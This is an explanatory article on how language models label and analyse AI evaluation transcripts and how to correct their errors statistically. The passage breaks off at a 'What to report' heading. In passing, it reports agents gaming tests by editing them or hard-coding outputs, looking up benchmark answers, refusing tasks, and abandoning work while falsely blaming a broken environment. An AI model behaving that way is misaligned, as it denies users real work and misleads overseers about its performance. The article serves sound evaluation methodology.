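# Using language models to label AI behaviour and analyse evaluation data: how reliable the results are and how to check them

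## What it means to have a language model label and analyse evaluation data

An AI evaluation is a test in which evaluators give a model a set of tasks, record what it does, and draw a conclusion about what it can do or how it tends to behave. People used to read the records, label what happened in each, and analyse the resulting data. Language models now do much of the labelling and analysis, so the findings depend on how well they do this work and on whether anyone checks it.

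A transcript is the record of a single run. It contains the prompts, the model's written reasoning, the commands the model sent to tools such as a code interpreter or a web browser, and whatever the tools sent back. An LLM classifier is a language model instructed to label a transcript, for example, as "cheated", "refused" or "gave up". The terms "judge", "grader" and "scanner" mean much the same thing. An AI analyst is a language model that analyses data with code tools, alone or under a researcher's direction.

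### Why nobody reads all the transcripts

Most of the bulk comes from agents, which are models that work in a loop: issue a command, look at the result, decide what to do next. A single task can run to thousands of actions and millions of tokens, according to Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. (A token is a chunk of text, on average about three quarters of an English word.)

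Suppose an evaluator runs each of 100 tasks ten times, because a model's behaviour varies between attempts. That produces 1,000 transcripts. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) logged 2.5 billion tokens of model calls over 21,730 agent runs, or about 115,000 tokens a run. At that rate, 1,000 transcripts would contain 115 million tokens, though this probably overstates the reading because agents usually resend earlier text with every call. A more cautious estimate comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, which studied nine models attempting 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times each. Many of the 6,390 transcripts were longer than 10,000 words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 670 hours to read 1,000 transcripts of that length. That is four months of full-time reading to answer one question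 about one model, and a new question may require rereading the transcripts.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that reporting only how many tasks a model passed leaves out too much. An agent that fixes a bug may have understood it or may have copied the fix from the project's own version history, and it gets the same pass mark either way. So people read a sample of the transcripts, and a classifier labels the rest.

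### One evaluation from start to finish

In this example, the 100 tasks are programming problems with automated tests. The evaluator wants to know how often the model cheats, meaning it gets the tests to pass without doing the work, and whether it cheats more on longer tasks. The example is invented, but most of the errors below resemble real ones.

An evaluation starts with running the model, and the setup can be faulty. A missing software package can make a task unsolvable, or the log may omit part of the instructions, so that readers can't tell whether the model was allowed to edit the tests. The UK AI Security Institute found that one of the nine models it tested repeated variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that" in at least 30% of its attempts. The pass rate counted these refusals as failures, so it may have understated what the model could do. Kirgis and colleagues found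 faults in 25 of the 50 tasks in a customer-service benchmark. After they removed those tasks, the average share of tasks that agents solved on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

Next, someone writes a rubric, which defines the labels and explains how a classifier or a person should assign them. These definitions can leave out cases they should cover. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) built a refusal classifier as a worked example in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*. They first searched for words like "sorry" and "dangerous", but this missed refusals worded differently. They then wrote a rubric with four categories. While checking the resulting labels, they noticed that some models had abandoned a task and blamed a broken environment, so they widened the definition of an indirect refusal to include this behaviour.

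The classifier then labels the 1,000 transcripts. It can miss a cheat in the middle of a long run, or flag a harmless edit to a test file as cheating. Dubois and colleagues report odder failures, in which classifiers start doing the task in the transcript instead of grading it, or cite content that isn't there.

Counting the labels is usually safe if the evaluator has decided exactly what to count. Suppose a model cheats in 50 of 1,000 runs, and those 50 runs are spread over 20 of 100 tasks. The model cheated in 5% of runs, and it cheated at least once on 20% of tasks. Both percentages are correct, but they estimate different estimands, the statistical term for the exact quantities an analysis is meant to estimate. Kirgis and colleagues also recommend counting passed and failed runs separately, since cheating that occurs almost entirely in failed runs has done little to inflate the model's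 score.

The next step is to fit a statistical model, such as a regression of cheating on task length. Ten runs at the same task tend to resemble one another, so 1,000 runs hold less information than 1,000 independent observations would. If the regression treats the runs as independent, its margins of error will be too narrow. One remedy that Kirgis and colleagues recommend is a mixed-effects regression, which gives each task its own baseline.

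Finally, someone concludes that longer tasks make the model cheat. The regression showed only that the model cheats more often on longer tasks. Those tasks may also be harder or have weaker tests.

### Two jobs, and how a mistake gets from one to the other

Labelling means assigning a label to each record in the data, and analysis means then counting the labels, fitting statistical models to them and drawing conclusions. A language model can do either. The UK AI Security Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes asking a model what happened in a particular run, and also having it search the whole database for statistical patterns.

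Labelling and analysis need different checks. A person can check a label by reading the one transcript it describes. An analysis depends on choices about which rows and variables to use, which statistical model to fit and how to calculate the error, and a person can't tell whether those choices were sensible by reading any single row.

Labelling errors pass into the analysis unnoticed, because the analyst usually receives only a column of ones and zeros and never reads the transcripts. Suppose a model cheats in 5% of runs regardless of task length, and the classifier catches 90% of cheating runs when the transcript is short but only 50% when it is long, with no false alarms. The column will then show 4.5% cheating on short tasks and 2.5% on long ones, and a correctly run regression on it will lead the analyst to conclude that the model cheats less on long tasks. Rerunning the code, or having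 a second analyst redo the analysis from the same column, will give the same result, because the error is in the labels.

Which labelling errors matter depends on how the labels are used. Kirgis and colleagues point out that someone looking for a rare incident, such as a coding agent deleting a database, can check every flagged case by hand, so they mainly need to worry about incidents the model missed. False alarms matter as well as misses when someone is estimating how a behaviour relates to success.

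One objection to using language models as evaluators is that they need evaluating too. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a fixed text is far easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, so a model that is a poor agent can still be competent at finding the behaviour. That seems right, but it only concerns relative difficulty. To find out how well a given classifier spots a given behaviour, an evaluator needs something to compare its labels with.

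### Constructs and reference labels

A construct is the property that a label is meant to capture, such as "cheating" or "faithful reasoning". *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) borrows a scheme from political science that separates four things people often confuse: the loose everyday concept, an explicit definition of it, the instrument that applies the definition, and the resulting measurements. In the invented evaluation, the loose concept is cheating, and the definition might be "changes the tests, or hard-codes the expected outputs, when the instructions ask for a general solution". The instrument is the rubric together with the classifier, and the measurements are the labels. If two people disagree about a label because they define cheating differently, a better classifier won't settle the disagreement.

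To test a classifier, evaluators compare its output with reference labels, which are the labels they agree to treat as correct. These normally come from people. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students judged whether phone-operating agents had completed their tasks, with two to four students on each run. Pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion. Dubois and colleagues advise keeping raters blind to the classifier's output and to the result the researcher hopes for. They also say one careful person may be enough to label a plain fact, such as whether a tool call succeeded, but judging harmfulness or tone takes several people.

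Sometimes there is no single right label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, studied items on which a reasonable rater could answer either yes or no. If raters must give one answer, their labels don't show that both were reasonable, and people and classifiers may choose differently. A reference label is a decision by particular people under particular instructions, and it can be a bad one. In the paper's experiment with five commercial models rating text for toxicity, the classifier selected by the usual validation method performed 34% worse than the one selected by the researchers' own method.

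### The two-by-two table

Once each transcript has a reference label and a classifier label, four counts describe the result. Here are invented figures for the 1,000 programming runs:

| | Reference label: cheated | Reference label: did not cheat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags it | 40 | 38 | 78 |
| Classifier does not flag it | 10 | 912 | 922 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of transcripts in which the behaviour really occurs (50 of 1,000, or 5%). Sensitivity, also called recall in machine learning, is the share of true cases that the classifier flags (40 of 50, or 80%). Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag (912 of 950, or 96%). The false-positive rate is the share of non-cases that it flags (38 of 950, or 4%).

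The false-positive rate is the share of innocent runs that are flagged, but people often confuse it with the share of flags that are wrong. In this table the false-positive rate is 4%, yet 38 of the 78 flags, nearly half, are wrong because there are far more innocent runs than guilty ones. The share of flags that are right, here 51%, is called precision.

### Agreement, and agreement by chance

Many papers report only the percentage of transcripts on which the classifier and the reference agree. In the table, they agree on 952 of 1,000, or 95.2%. That is barely higher than the 95% a classifier would score if it never flagged anything.

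Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this. Cohen's first illustration, as *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* recounts, was a pair of clinical psychologists sorting people into schizophrenic, neurotic and brain-damaged. The formula is

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

where Po is the agreement observed and Pe is the agreement to expect if each rater kept the same overall mix of labels but scattered them at random. The top of the fraction is the agreement beyond chance, and the bottom is the most that anyone could have achieved beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

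If two raters each flag 3 of 100 transcripts, with no overlap, they disagree about six and agree that the other 94 are clean, so their observed agreement (Po) is 0.94. By chance, they would both flag a transcript with probability 0.03 × 0.03 and both pass it with probability 0.97 × 0.97, so their expected agreement (Pe) is 0.9418. Kappa is then (0.94 − 0.9418) / (1 − 0.9418), or about −0.03, which means they agree slightly less often than they would by chance.

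In *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for phone assistants, a language model and human annotators agreed on 95.7% of rubric criteria, with a kappa of 0.89. These figures imply that chance agreement was only about 60%, which left plenty of room to do better than chance. The programming table has almost the same raw agreement but a kappa of 0.60, and the classifier that flags nothing has a kappa of exactly 0.

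Kappa depends on the base rate, so values from different datasets are not directly comparable, and no single threshold for a good value applies to every dataset. It also measures agreement rather than correctness, so two raters who misread the rubric in the same way can still have a high kappa.

### Early history: models as judges of chat answers, 2023 to 2025

The practice grew out of using language models to judge which of two chatbots gave the better answer. The standard reference is *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had six models answer 80 two-part questions, collected about 3,000 votes from 58 expert raters, mostly graduate students, and asked GPT-4, a leading model of the day, to vote as well. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time and the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time,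 compared with 50% expected by chance. With ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%, compared with 33% by chance.

The same paper described weaknesses that later work repeatedly examined. When GPT-4 compared two very similar answers in both orders, it gave a consistent verdict in only 65% of cases. It sometimes preferred an answer that was longer only because of padding. On ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgements, including at least one on a problem it could solve when asked separately. When the prompt included a solution GPT-4 had produced independently, the failures fell to 3. Zheng and colleagues also noted that they had studied helpfulness and largely neglected safety.

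Other groups soon trained models specifically for judging, and some gave them explicit rubrics to apply. *FairJudge* (2026) traces this work from 2023 onwards. By 2025 evaluators were using language models to analyse long agent transcripts. Kapoor and colleagues did this on four benchmarks and found agents that had looked up a benchmark's answers online. They also found a data leak in one of their own test setups, after they had paid for the runs. The literature has grown quickly since. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 core studies published between 2024 and August 2026. In some current work, a language model is the annotator. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), separate instances of Anthropic's model Claude each read one transcript and filled in a record of what went wrong, producing 96 records in all. An automated check confirmed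 that every record followed the required format, but it did not test whether the records were correct.

### Why choosing the better answer is a different task

It would be convenient if the 2023 agreement figures carried over to transcript labelling. There are several reasons to doubt it.

A model comparing two answers doesn't need a fixed standard, because if it is too harsh, it is too harsh on both and the ranking stays the same. A model deciding whether a run counts as cheating has to set a threshold and apply it consistently across a thousand transcripts. Zheng and colleagues warned that absolute scores would probably shift more than comparisons when the judging model changes.

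The two tasks also yield different quantities. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish a win rate, the share of comparisons that one model wins, from the prevalence of a property in a model's output. Raw agreement is fairly informative when two closely matched chatbots each win about half the time. It means very little for a rare property such as cheating, which might occur in one run in twenty or one in a thousand.

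A person who prefers the chattier answer is not mistaken, so a language model judging answers has to predict that preference. Labelling behaviour instead requires it to establish facts, such as whether an agent overwrote a test file. The evidence may be a single command among hundreds that counts as cheating only because of an instruction given at the start. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, notes that grading an agent's steps requires following how each one depends on earlier ones, while grading its output requires looking only at the final result. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), three people labelled each of 200 coding-agent runs. Language models agreed strongly with them on contained questions, such as the check on file reading, but struggled to judge whether the agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action in a long log.

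## How labelling errors change a reported rate or comparison

Anyone who knows a classifier's sensitivity and specificity can calculate in advance how far it will distort a rate. The arithmetic is the same as for a medical screening test, and epidemiologists worked most of it out decades ago. The calculation matters most for rare behaviours, which are often what safety evaluators look for.

### From the true rate to the reported rate

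Write θ for the true rate, Se for sensitivity, Sp for specificity and p for the share of transcripts that the classifier flags. A share θ of the transcripts are real cases, and the classifier flags a fraction Se of those. The other 1 − θ are innocent, and it wrongly flags a fraction 1 − Sp of those. Adding the two gives

p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ)

Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 transcripts and the model cheated in 1% of them. The classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, which most people would call good. It correctly flags 90 of the 100 real cases, but it also flags 2% of the other 9,900 transcripts, which is 198. The reported rate is therefore 288 out of 10,000, or 2.88%, nearly three times the true rate, and only 31% of the flags are correct.

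With the same classifier, the reported cheating rate would be 2% for a model that never cheated. If the true rate doubled from 1% to 2%, the reported rate would rise only from 2.88% to 3.76%.

Using more transcripts doesn't correct this error. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.55% to 3.21% around the 2.88%, which excludes the true value. With a million transcripts, the interval would be narrower but still centred on the wrong number. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated a judge with error rates of 10% and 30% and found that, for all but a few values of the true rate, intervals built this way almost never contained it.

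At those few values, misses and false alarms cancel. This happens when the true rate θ equals (1 − Sp) / [(1 − Sp) + (1 − Se)], which for the cheating classifier is 0.02 / 0.12, or about 17%. The classifier overstates cheating when the true rate is below 17% and understates it when the true rate is above.

### Working backwards from the reported rate

Solving the equation for θ gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests:

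θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example this is (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1), or 0.0088 / 0.88, which is exactly 1%. The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect classifier. It is 0 for a classifier that flags at random, and the formula is then undefined because it divides by zero.

The trouble is that nobody knows the error rates exactly. If the evaluator believed that specificity was 98.5% instead of 98%, the corrected rate would be 1.56%. A belief of 97.5% would give 0.43%, and 97% would give a negative rate. Half a percentage point of specificity is hard to pin down, too. An evaluator who hand-labels 500 random transcripts will find about 495 innocent ones, and the standard error of the specificity estimated from them is 0.63 points. (A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, and a 95% interval extends about two of them each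 way.)

Lee and colleagues give a formula that carries this uncertainty into the corrected rate:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here n is the number of machine-labelled transcripts, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of human-labelled transcripts without and with the behaviour. Running the classifier on more transcripts shrinks only the term containing n. With 500 randomly chosen transcripts labelled by hand, the standard error on a rate of 1% is about 0.75 percentage points, and nearly 90% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the specificity.

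### Errors in a comparison

Evaluators often care more about the difference between two rates than about either rate alone, for example when they want to know whether a new model cheats more than the old one. Classifier errors sometimes nearly cancel when you subtract one rate from the other, but not always.

Call the reported rate minus the true rate the signed error, b. From the first formula,

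b = (1 − Sp)(1 − θ) − (1 − Se)θ

False alarms push b up and misses push it down. For two models or conditions, A and B, it follows that

reported difference − true difference = b(A) − b(B)

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, derives this for comparisons between prompts and notes that epidemiologists have used the same algebra since the 1950s.

If the classifier has the same sensitivity and specificity for both models, the reported difference is the true difference multiplied by J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). For example, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, true cheating rates of 1% and 3% would be reported as 2.88% and 4.64%, so the gap shrinks from 2 percentage points to 1.76. The models are still ranked correctly, but the one that cheats three times as often appears to cheat only 1.6 times as often.

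Classifier error rates that differ between models are more dangerous than equal ones. Suppose two models, A and B, each cheat in 1% of runs, and the classifier catches 90% of cheating in both. Its specificity is 98% on A but only 96% on B, because B writes longer and messier logs. It will report cheating rates of 2.88% for A and 4.86% for B, a gap of about two percentage points even though the true rates are equal. If A really cheated in 2% of runs, twice as often as B, its reported rate would be 3.76%, and it would still appear more honest than B.

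When both models cheat equally, the pooled accuracy is 96.9%, but the comparison between them can still be badly wrong because pooled accuracy ignores the direction of the errors and which group they fall in. If 3% of the labels across two equal groups are wrong, all of them could be false alarms in one group, which would put the comparison off by 6 percentage points. For behaviours that occur in 1% or 2% of runs, that error would be larger than any real difference between the groups.

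### Crayton's test with invented films

Crayton looked for this problem in a study of six models. Each model answered 180 questions about cities, films and scientists that do not exist, under six prompt conditions. One follow-up, for example, neutrally asked the model to reconsider, while others insisted that the invented thing was real. Crayton measured whether each response made an unsupported factual claim about the invented thing. An automatic scorer labelled the responses, using fixed rules for the clear ones and a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, for the ambiguous ones.

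The reference labels also came from language models, with Mistral Large 3 as the main rater and MiniMax M3 as the second. No person labelled anything. Below, "error" means a disagreement with Mistral Large 3.

In a balanced sample of 288 responses, 48 from each condition, the scorer did well overall, with an F1 score of 0.916 (F1 combines precision and sensitivity and has a maximum of 1). False-positive rates for individual conditions ranged from 2.6% (1 of 38) to 33.3% (7 of 21), and signed errors ranged from −4.2 to +14.6 points. The counts are small, and a statistical test couldn't rule out that the underlying false-positive rates were all equal. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference between two conditions would take about 292 innocent responses in each.

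Crayton also drew a separate sample of 550 responses that deliberately favoured difficult ones. The same scorer's F1 on this sample was only 0.669. Hard cases help show how a classifier fails, but accuracy measured on them is a poor estimate of its accuracy on the full set.

The better evidence comes from matched cases. Crayton took 300 pairs of a question and a model, collected a response under each of four follow-ups, and had both raters label all 1,200 responses. Three comparisons came out as follows, in percentage points:

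| Comparison | Automatic scorer | Mistral Large 3 (95% interval) | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressing certainty that the model knows the answer, versus neutral | +9.3 | +2.3 (−3.2 to +7.8) | +2.3 |
| Also insisting that the thing exists and asking for an unhedged answer, versus neutral | +11.3 | +7.0 (+2.1 to +11.8) | +10.7 |
| The same insistence, versus telling the model to assume existence and answer directly | −16.3 | −16.7 (−22.3 to −11.1) | −19.0 |

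Merely expressing certainty seems to produce many more unsupported claims according to the scorer's labels, but with Mistral's labels for the same responses, most of the effect disappears and the rest could be chance. The scorer's labels overstated the difference by 7.0 points (interval 1.3 to 12.8), although they were almost exactly right for the previous comparison. Readers could not have used a single accuracy figure for the scorer to tell which of the three results to trust.

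Crayton then tried the Rogan-Gladen correction on the second comparison, with separate error rates for each condition. The estimate fell from 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. The correction was far too imprecise to use because there were only 48 labelled responses per condition.

The choice of reference raters limits what the study can establish. The two raters disagreed on 57 of the 1,200 labels, and changing as few as seven labels would erase the 2.3-point difference. The raters may also share mistakes. Crayton showed that two reasonable ways of machine-labelling the same responses can support different conclusions. Deciding which is closer to the truth would require human labels.

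### Adding a random sample that people have read

The Rogan-Gladen method estimates two error rates and then divides by a number that may be small. There is a more direct way to use human labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the average machine label over all the data and add the average difference between the human and machine labels in a random sample:

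estimate = machine average + average of (human label − machine label)

In the running example, the machine average is 2.88%. In a random sample of 500 transcripts, people would find about 5 real cases, while the classifier would flag about 14. The average difference between the human and machine labels is −1.88 points, and adding this to the machine average gives an estimate of 1%. The estimate is right on average however bad the classifier is, as long as the sample is random. Survey statisticians have long used the same method, called the difference estimator.

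Overwriting the machine labels with human ones wherever human ones exist is a common shortcut that looks similar but doesn't work. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of the risks of machine annotation, warns that this can leave bias from the remaining machine labels. In the example, replacing 500 of the 10,000 labels leaves nearly all of the bias, moving the reported rate only from 2.88% to 2.79%.

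An evaluator wants an estimate that is precise as well as right on average. With 500 hand labels and 10,000 machine labels, the prediction-powered estimate has a standard error of about 0.66 points. Reporting the share of cheating in the 500 hand-labelled transcripts alone would give a standard error of 0.44 points, so the machine labels make the estimate less precise here.

This happens because each estimate depends on counting something rare in the 500 transcripts. The estimate from hand labels alone depends on the number of real cases, which averages 5 and typically varies by about 2.2 between samples. The corrected estimate depends on the number of classifier mistakes, which averages 10.4 (9.9 false alarms and 0.5 misses) and typically varies by about 3.2. Dividing these variations by 500 gives 0.44 and 0.64 percentage points, which account for nearly all of each estimate's standard error.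 The corrected estimate is less precise because the classifier errs in 2.1% of transcripts, while cheating occurs in only 1%. If the classifier's specificity were 99.5%, mistakes would be rarer than cheating, and the corrected estimate would have a standard error of about 0.36 points.

### Tuning the correction

The remedy is to trust the classifier less. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, acknowledge that the original method can do worse than hand labels alone, and they add a weight, λ:

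estimate = human average in the sample + λ × (machine average elsewhere − machine average in the sample)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the classifier, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The bracket measures whether the sample contained unusually many or few flagged transcripts. If it contained too many, it probably contained too many real cases as well, and the estimate should come down a little, by an amount that depends on how well a flag predicts a real case.

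*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for the best weight, which here is about 0.30, close to the 31% chance that a flag is right. With this weight, the standard error falls to about 0.38 points, slightly lower than with hand labels alone. Getting the same precision by hand would take about 675 labels, so running the classifier on 10,000 transcripts saves the evaluator from reading about 175 more.

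Chen and colleagues also prove that, for yes-or-no labels in large samples, the tuned method is as precise as any standard method can be, the untuned method is less precise, and Rogan-Gladen is the least precise of the three. They then tested the methods on human votes between pairs of chatbots, using 10% of the votes as hand labels. Intervals from raw machine labels were erratic and in several cases never contained the true win rate. On a 100-point scale, the 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide for the tuned method and 76 to 96 points wide for Rogan-Gladen.

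The evaluator has to estimate λ from the data, which is difficult when the behaviour is rare. If it happens in 1% of runs, a sample of 500 contains about five real cases on average, and about one sample in 25 contains one or none. The guarantee that tuning λ does no harm is a large-sample result, and Chen and colleagues' simulations went no lower than a true rate of 10%. An evaluator studying something that happens in 1% of runs, or 0.1%, can't assume that the published intervals will have their stated coverage.

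### Choosing which transcripts to read

A simple random sample is an inefficient way to study a rare behaviour, because the classifier will not have flagged about 486 of the 500 transcripts, and very few of those will contain the behaviour. The evaluator can instead use stratified sampling, which means dividing the transcripts into flagged and unflagged groups, drawing a random sample from each, and weighting each group's result by the group's size.

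Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) give the variance of such an estimate in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*. Each group contributes the square of its share of the population, multiplied by the variance of the labels within it and divided by the number of its transcripts that people label. This contribution is reduced when people have read a large part of the group. Suppose people read all 288 flagged transcripts, finding 90 real cases, and 212 of the 9,712 unflagged ones. The flagged group then adds no uncertainty, because people have read all of it. The only uncertainty is how many real cases are among the unflagged transcripts, and the standard error is about 0.21 percentage points, less than half that of a simple random sample of the same size.

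The most precise way to divide 500 labels between flagged and unflagged transcripts is Neyman allocation, which gives each group labels in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of the labels within it. In the example, that means labelling about 150 flagged and 350 unflagged transcripts, for a standard error of 0.18 points. This is slightly more precise than reading every flagged transcript. Dividing the labels in proportion to group size alone, with 14 flagged and 486 unflagged, is only about as precise as the tuned correction.

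| Method, with 500 hand labels | Centred on | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Machine labels only, uncorrected | 2.88% | 0.17 |
| Rogan-Gladen, random sample | 1% | 0.75 |
| Prediction-powered, untuned | 1% | 0.66 |
| Hand labels only, random sample | 1% | 0.44 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 1% | 0.38 |
| All 288 flagged and 212 unflagged | 1% | 0.21 |
| 150 flagged and 350 unflagged | 1% | 0.18 |

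The two stratified figures apply to the rate in these particular 10,000 transcripts. They rise to 0.23 and 0.21 when the rate is used to estimate the model's underlying tendency. All the figures assume that the transcripts are independent, but ten runs of the same task are not.

The 0.21 also makes the method look better than it is, because the unflagged group contains only ten real cases and a sample of 212 will usually contain none. The evaluator would then report 0.90% and, with the standard formula, a standard error of zero. An exact calculation shows that finding no misses in 212 transcripts is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 1.4% in that group, which would put the overall rate as high as 2.3%. Reading all the flagged transcripts establishes that there are at least 90 cases, but the upper bound depends on how many unflagged transcripts the evaluator reads.

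Evaluators can also group transcripts by confidence. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the judge's confidence in its verdict. Choi and colleagues use the confidence of the model under test, and they stress that the scores needn't be accurate as long as they separate groups with different error rates. When they spread 200 labels equally over the groups for GPT-5.5's answers to a multiple-choice benchmark, the typical error was 4.56 points, against 2.46 when they spread the labels in proportion to group size. Proportional allocation did well there because most answers sat in one large group and wrong answers were common, at about 20%, but it works poorly for rare behaviour.

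### When the labels go into a regression

Many analyses estimate more than an average. The classifier that missed more cheating in long transcripts produced a false trend, and correcting the overall rate would not have removed it.

Design-based supervised learning handles this case. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed it for social scientists who label documents by machine and then regress the labels on something else. It works in three steps. People label a sample of documents, where the researcher has set the probability of choosing each one. A statistical model then learns to predict the human label from the machine label and whatever else is known about the document. Finally, every document gets a corrected label:

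corrected label = prediction + (R/π) × (human label − prediction)

R is 1 if a person read the document and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the researcher would choose it for reading. The prediction for an unread document stays the same.

Individual corrected labels can fall far outside the range from 0 to 1. Suppose each transcript has a 5% chance of being read, and the prediction for a flagged one is 0.31. If a person reads it and finds no cheating, its corrected label is 0.31 + 20 × (0 − 0.31), or about −5.9. If they find cheating, it is about 14.1. Each transcript that someone reads represents 20 like it, so the prediction's error is multiplied by 20. The errors average out across transcripts, and a regression on the corrected labels estimates the same thing as a regression on human labels for every transcript. In the task-length example, people reading long transcripts would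 find cheats that the classifier missed, and the slope estimated from the corrected labels would account for them.

The method requires every document to have a known, nonzero chance of being selected for human review. If people review only the transcripts the model flagged, no formula can estimate how many cases the model missed. The evaluator can sample flagged transcripts at a higher rate than unflagged ones, as long as they record the selection probabilities.

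Egami and colleagues show that highly accurate labels can still produce unreliable estimates. In one of their simulations, the machine labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals from a regression on them contained the true value only 40% of the time. With corrected labels, the intervals contained it at the stated 95% rate. The correction method also produced low bias and reliable intervals in tests on 18 datasets.

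All of this assumes that the human labels are correct, but people disagree about hard transcripts. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, extend the method to the common arrangement where two ordinary raters label a sample and an expert decides the labels for a random part of it. They first use the expert's decisions to correct the raters' labels, then use the corrected labels to correct the machine's. In simulations, including some built on real Wikipedia comments, this cut the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using the expert's labels alone, when the raters' labels were informative. The expert must still review some cases where the raters agreed, because both raters can make the same mistake.

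### Borrowing error rates from another dataset

Hand labels are expensive, so evaluators would like to measure a classifier's error rates once and reuse them on new data. Methods for correcting a reported rate with these error rates differ in which changes in the data they can handle.

Lee and colleagues consider what happens when the base rate differs between the test set and the real data. An evaluator might test the cheating classifier on a purpose-built set in which half the transcripts contain cheating. The human-labelled rate on that set is 4 points higher than the machine-labelled rate, because misses outnumber false alarms. Adding 4 points to the 2.88% from the real data gives 6.88%, which is far too high. The Rogan-Gladen correction still gives 1% if the classifier's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets, because it uses only those two figures from the test set. Lee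 and colleagues prefer it for this reason, despite its wider intervals.

The weak point is the "may be". Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, checked whether a judge's error rates stay the same from one model to another. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known answers, and Mistral Large judged whether each response was correct. Gemma was truly better by 4.8 points. The judge was much worse at assessing it, however, with a J of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead:

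| Method | Estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one shared set of error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered, separate hand labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw labels gave a confident result in the wrong direction, and the shared correction made the error worse because it divides any mismatch in error rates by J. When J is 0.1, a mismatch that shifts the reported gap by 2 points shifts the corrected gap by 20. Only the tuned method gave the correct direction, but its interval did not contain the true value.

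Fiedler suggests comparing J between the two models as a warning sign. This gave a clear warning in biology but not on mathematics questions, where the difference in J could have been due to chance. The models were almost tied in mathematics (a true gap of 0.3 points), but the shared correction still gave a confident estimate of an 8.9-point gap in Qwen's favour.

The two camps mostly answer different questions. An evaluator who uses error rates measured on an old model needs the Rogan-Gladen correction, and must also assume that those rates hold for the new model. That assumption can fail badly when the new model writes differently from the old one. An evaluator who already has the transcripts can usually avoid the assumption by reading a random sample from each model.

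### Whether the classifier saves any reading

Choi and colleagues compared the number of human labels needed to correct a judge's results with the number needed to reach the same precision by hand-labelling a random sample. They had eight models judge one another's answers on a text benchmark, which made 56 pairings. Using the judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of these pairings, and in none of the 56 on a benchmark with images.

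A judge's accuracy on a given model's answers was a poor guide to whether using it would reduce the number of human labels needed. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but correcting its verdicts would have taken four times as many human labels as using human labels alone. GPT-5.5 answers about 81% of these questions correctly, so a judge that accepts nearly every answer will look accurate while barely separating right answers from wrong ones. By the same formula, correcting the cheating classifier would take about 2.6 times as many human labels as ignoring it.

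Lee and colleagues reached a similar result on human votes between chatbots. None of the seven judges they tried on those votes beat human labelling alone, but a judge on an easier benchmark did.

These results are weaker evidence against the judge than they seem. Both groups used the Rogan-Gladen correction, the least precise of the three that Chen and colleagues compared, and a tuned correction would have narrowed or removed the judge's disadvantage. However, Choi and colleagues favoured the judge by leaving out the work of finding enough right and wrong answers to label. Neither comparison covers using a classifier to choose what people read, which is the use that helps most with rare behaviour.

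### What to report

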